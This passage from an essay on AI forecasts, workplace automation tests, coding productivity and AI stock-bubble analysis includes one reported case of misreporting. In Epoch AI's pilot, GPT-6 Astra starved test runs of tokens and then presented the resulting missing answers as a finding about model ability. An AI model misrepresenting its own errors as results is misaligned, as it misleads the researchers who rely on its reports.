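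The missed forecasts are related. A single faster trend raised the mathematics score, the programming score and the length of tasks, so anyone who expected the slower trend was wrong about all three. The seven misses in the table may reflect closer to two errors of judgement, one about how quickly the models would improve and one about how much customers would pay.

A different set of forecasters did much better over part of the same period. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, compared survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with results on five benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Epoch AI judged the medians about right or fairly close on four of the five and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. It later corrected the result on one of the four, a test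 of simple computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6%, which is further from the forecast of 60%. Still, these respondents had already expected FrontierMath scores to reach a level in 2025 that Todd, eight months into that year, did not expect by the end of 2026.

Assessments of longer-term AI forecasts differ. In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, including folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the survey after ChatGPT's release and rated the experts as a group "just right". The newsletter Planned Obsolescence concluded that most experts were surprised by the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023. Both assessments can be right, because experts can predict well on average across 32 milestones and still be surprised by the one technology that comes to dominate the field.

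The forecast of 2054 was still wrong. But this evidence suggests that "almost everyone underestimated it" is a finding about particular panels over 18 months of rapid progress, and that it is best supported in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested how AI models handle office work that has no answer key by giving six of them 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Its staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged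 65%.

They count meeting 65% of the requirements as a failed task, because somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes, and the requirements a model meets may be the easy ones. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style, with many examples to copy, Fable 5.1 included so much that the chart communicated little.

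Epoch AI ran the test again in November with newer models, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI's staff gave Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable gained 17 points in a few weeks, a quick rise that doesn't suggest open-ended work is out of reach.

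The test also has a selection problem, in the opposite direction from Todd's. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task that AI masters, its results will keep showing no mastered tasks. The test is also small, with 11 tasks from one research organisation. The organisation's staff knew what they wanted and might mark a stranger's work more harshly than a colleague's.

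Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, had early access to Fable 5.2 and was far more impressed. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He adds that this definition leaves out most jobs, since computer work is only one part of them, and that the model is still much worse than people at some parts of many tasks. His description of the model seems much the same as Epoch AI's.

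### Revenue, and what programmers did with more code

Forecasters also underestimated revenue. In late 2022 OpenAI, which had good reason to sound confident to investors, projected revenue of $1 billion for 2024, but the actual figure was about $3.7 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the superforecasters' revenue figure about five months early. Even *AI 2027*, which was meant to describe an unusually fast path, put the largest company's revenue at little more than half of what Anthropic was earning by September 2026.

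Revenue shows that customers will pay for AI products, but not whether the seller makes a profit or what customers get for their money. Software development is the best place to study what customers get, since programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records of their work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reviews) doubled, and the share that the company later undid did not rise. However, developers who know their managers are counting pull requests can split one change into two, so the amount of useful work may not have doubled.

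A study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang looked at finished software as well as code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. A rough calculation suggests how both increases can be real. Suppose that writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while testing, reviewing and deciding what to build take as long as before. Each release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77% of the old time, so a team can release 30% more. Even if writing code took no time at all, the team could release only 56% more.

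The flat downloads are the more worrying result for anyone who sells the software. People have limited time for new programs, so if every company releases 30% more of them, most of the extra releases compete for the same users. But downloads are a poor measure of some kinds of value. A company that uses AI to write a tool for its own warehouse may save money even if nobody downloads it.

### The report that 95% of company projects earned nothing

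In August 2025, weaker evidence about returns became a big news story. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), opened by claiming that companies had put $30 to $40 billion into generative AI and that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return". On 18 August, *Fortune* ran the headline "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing".

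The team had interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers at four industry conferences, and read about more than 300 AI projects that companies had disclosed. It counted a project as a success only if it got past the pilot stage and had a measurable effect six months after the pilot. Many useful projects would fail that test. A company that never measured its chatbot's effect on profit is counted as having seen no effect, and the time saved when a legal department responds to contracts a day faster may not show up in the accounts.

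The sample is also too small to support such a precise number. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations in the interviews, it represents two or three companies. Three successes out of 52 are compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 16%, and that range does not account for the possibility that people who attend such conferences differ from other managers. The researchers described their figures as only directionally accurate.

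The report's own figures don't support the headline, either. Of the organisations studied, 60% had looked into AI systems built for a particular business task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a system into use. A fair headline from these figures would have been that three in four organisations that ran a pilot had not gone on to regular use. That is still a poor result for the vendors, though new business software often fares badly.

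Other figures in the same report could have supported a headline that workers had adopted AI faster than their bosses. Nearly 40% of organisations had deployed a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, while employees in more than 90% of organisations used personal AI tools for work, often without telling the company. NANDA also had an interest in the findings, since it develops technology for connecting AI agents and the report advised companies to buy systems that remember and adapt. Most of the coverage left out this advice.

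On 19 August the Nasdaq fell about 1.5%, Nvidia 3.5% and the software company Palantir more than 9%. Journalists blamed the report and a remark by Altman a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI. Investors were also waiting for a speech by Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, and the Nasdaq rose nearly 2% on 22 August when he hinted at lower interest rates. The report had been in circulation since July, so if it did move prices, it did so through headlines about it. DeepSeek's model had similarly been public for a week before Nvidia's shares fell.

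### Two papers on whether AI shares are in a bubble

Nobody can observe the earnings that investors expect, so some statisticians look for signs of a bubble in the price itself. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, start from an equation that predicts a share's price on one day from its price the day before:

x(t) = μ + δ × x(t−1) + φ(1) × Δx(t−1) + … + φ(L) × Δx(t−L) + u(t)

Here x is the price, μ a constant, Δx the change in price on each of the last L days, and u the day's surprise. If δ equals 1, the best guess for today's price is yesterday's price, apart from a slow drift. If δ is greater than 1, each gain tends to make the next one larger. With δ at 1.01, and ignoring the other terms, a price grows twelvefold in 250 trading days. Sarkar and Wells re-estimate δ with each new day's price. They date the start of a bubble to the first day the evidence that δ exceeds 1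 crosses a threshold, and the end to the day it drops below another.

Researchers had already used tests of this kind to date the internet bubble of the 1990s. Most of these tests assume that the surprises stay about the same size over time. But AI companies' share prices swing wildly in some months and hardly at all in others, and an ordinary burst of wild days can make the tests detect a bubble that isn't there. Sarkar and Wells allow the size of the surprises to change. They also use a separate threshold for the end of a bubble, because the old one was designed for wandering prices, and a price that has been exploding for months behaves differently.

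They applied the test to 12 large companies, using mainly prices since 2020, and found exuberance in many of them at different times. Tesla's bubble ran from June 2020 to March 2021 and Nvidia's from January to August 2024, while Alphabet and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC showed the strongest signs of exuberance in the current cycle. Many more of the companies counted as exuberant under the older test.

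This test does not include profits, so it cannot distinguish a bubble from a steep rise in price caused by rising profits. By this test, Nvidia's bubble ended in August 2024, but the shares reached $147 that November, up from about $18 at the start of 2023, and the company was worth $4.49 trillion in March 2026. Investors' earlier optimism had therefore not proved foolish. Sarkar and Wells also chose firms that were among the most valuable in March 2026, and a test for steep rises was bound to find some among shares that had already risen so much.

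The test dates the start of the Nasdaq bubble to April 1995, when the index was still below 1,000. At its lowest point after the crash, in October 2002, the index stood at 1,114. Dividends and interest aside, an investor who sold on the test's signal and never bought back would have done worse than one who ignored it and held through the crash.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, instead ask what the shares ought to be worth. Their paper is largely a review, and it proposes tests more than it reports results. Its central measure, residual exuberance, is the gap between the logarithm of the price and the logarithm of an estimated fundamental value. The measure depends heavily on that estimate. For example, a share might trade at 25 times next year's dividend while investors require a return of 10% a year. If the analyst expects dividends to grow by 6% a year, the fundamental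 value is also 25 times the dividend and there is no exuberance. If the analyst expects 5% growth, the fundamental value is 20 times the dividend and the share looks 25% too expensive.

Wang and Chen propose looking at several signs together: how much each company's business depends on AI, its likely cash flows, how its price has moved, investor mood, the rate of new share issues, and whether spending on equipment can pay for itself. They conclude from evidence up to May 2026 that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They see the bubble in privately held developers of large models, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They think the big listed suppliers have real earnings. Nvidia reported revenue of $81.6 billion for a single quarter.

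Sarkar and Wells find their strongest current signals in Alphabet and TSMC, both very profitable, while Wang and Chen see most of the danger in private companies, which have no daily share price to test. The disagreement comes from their methods at least as much as from the market. Wang and Chen's view of the listed suppliers also has a weakness. Nvidia's revenue comes from other companies' spending, so if the buyers of its chips are overinvesting, its earnings are part of the boom and aren't evidence that the boom is sound.

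A finding by Greenwood and colleagues (2019), cited by Wang and Chen, is probably the best guide to how useful either kind of test is. When the shares of a whole industry rise very steeply, a crash becomes more likely, but average returns afterwards are not necessarily lower. An investor could therefore accept every sign of a bubble in AI and still have no good reason to sell.

### The autumn of 2026

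On 5 November 2026, two days after the American midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record. Linford (2026), in *Nasdaq selloff signals a costlier, slower AI buildout*, estimates that the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost about $1.8 trillion in value and links the loss to local votes on AI data centres. Voters had just passed about 38 of 44 measures to limit the centres, and in Perry, Ohio, 87% voted to make subsidised data-centre campuses post bonds. After further falls and rallies, the Composite closed at 24,187 on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026), about 0.5% below its 5 November close.

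Chipmakers fared worse. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the Philadelphia semiconductor index lost a quarter of its value over October and November. That is much less than the 78% the Nasdaq lost after its 2000 peak, but it is too early to know whether the chip index will fall further.

The votes fit the theory that uncertainty had held prices up. If towns can stop a data centre, the fastest growth becomes less likely, and in Pástor and Veronesi's model the price can fall a lot when the best outcome is ruled out, even if the most likely one is unchanged. But chip shares had been falling through October, before the votes, and the worries about borrowing that journalists reported were older still. The timing alone doesn't show whether prices fell because of bad news about construction or because investors' mood had already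 changed and the votes gave them an excuse to sell.

Borrowing to fund the AI boom could hurt even people who own no AI shares. In its Financial Stability Report of late November, the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. "Circular" describes deals such as a chipmaker investing in an AI company that uses the money to buy chips from it. The sale is real but depends on the seller's own money, and if one company in the circle gets into trouble, several others lose both a customer and an investment. The Bank still considered share prices "stretched" on some measures after the falls.

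Professional investors had come to a similar view of the spending. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, a record net 38% (the share saying "too much" minus the share saying "too little") said that companies were investing too much. The figure a year earlier was 20%, also a record at the time. Fund managers can sell their shares if they disagree with how companies spend, but many evidently kept them. They may have expected the spending to pay off for some firms, or hoped to sell before others did, and their answers don't show which.

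Gartner had already moved generative AI into the "trough of disillusionment" on its 2025 chart for AI, noting that fewer than 30% of the managers in charge of AI said their chief executives were happy with the return. In January 2026 it forecast that AI would remain in the trough throughout the year, but also that worldwide AI spending would reach about $2.5 trillion, 44% more than in 2025. Given that growth, the trough at most describes the mood of corporate buyers, and it came while the models were improving faster than most forecasters had thought possible.

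### Marcus, Todd and Kapoor

Gary Marcus has argued since August 2023 that the finances of generative AI won't work. In an essay asking what would happen if the technology turned out to be a dud, he pointed out that investors were assuming markets worth trillions while revenue was perhaps in the hundreds of millions. In early 2024 he predicted that several companies would soon have models as good as GPT-4, that none would have a lasting advantage, and that price wars would keep profits thin. Much of this happened within the year.

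His argument is now strongest if he grants that the models are good. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion for AI-related capital spending in 2026 alone. If those purchases last five years on average, they lose about $153 billion in value every year, one and a half times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July. That figure excludes electricity, salaries and equipment bought in 2027. Customers can easily switch to a rival model, and rivals catch up within months. Such an industry can be very useful and still earn poor returns for its investors, as airlines often have.

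The case has two weaknesses. First, the comparison leaves out what Google, Meta and Microsoft earn by using AI in their own products, and buildings and power lines last much longer than five years. Second, Marcus has badly misjudged the technology before. He expected the models' unreliability to keep customers away, but customers came, and a year before the mathematical results of 2026 he thought such results were fantasy. Neither mistake refutes the depreciation calculations, but he may also be misjudging what people will pay for AI.

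Todd's case rests on the same record. People who said progress was about to stall have repeatedly been wrong, and people who doubted the revenue have been wrong too. When forecasts keep being too low, it makes sense to expect the next one to be too low as well. If the companies' sales keep exceeding forecasts as they have since 2025, spending that looks reckless today could look cautious in a few years.

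That reasoning is weaker now that people have noticed the errors. Todd says that he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Others have presumably learned too, and once forecasters adjust, their next error can be in either direction. The past errors are an even weaker guide to share prices, because investors were never as sceptical as the superforecasters. An investor gains only if AI does better than the expectations already built into the price, which Todd's scoring doesn't measure.

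Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree with Todd that AI is transformative and that the models will keep improving quickly. They disagree with him about the pace of the transformation, which they think depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation, so a hundred promising molecules could wait in a queue that moves no faster than before. They want to ask whether trials can be made faster, and they criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake.

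*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, classes electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so calling AI normal was not a forecast that its effects would be small. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users that summer. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers who had come to agree with them because of that disappointment that they might not have understood the view.

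This reading accounts for more of the evidence than the other two. It explains why programmers could raise their coding activity by up to 180% but release only 30% more software, and why, as Todd and most forecasters expected, AI has not yet had a large effect on economic growth or employment. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents.

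Their theses are hard to test because they set no dates or speeds. Almost any delay can count as a bottleneck, and a fast change can count as the removal of one. Their claim about open-ended work is easier to test, and they plan to repeat the experiment as models improve. Fable 5.2's 82% on Epoch AI's tasks, if it holds up, suggests that the gap in open-ended work may close sooner than the institutional ones.

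If Kapoor and colleagues are right, investors have reason to worry even if Marcus is wrong about the models. A cloud company that borrows to buy chips has perhaps five years to earn the money back. A hospital that has to retrain its staff, renegotiate its insurance and wait for a regulator could easily take longer than that to become a large customer, and by then its payments would go towards newer chips.
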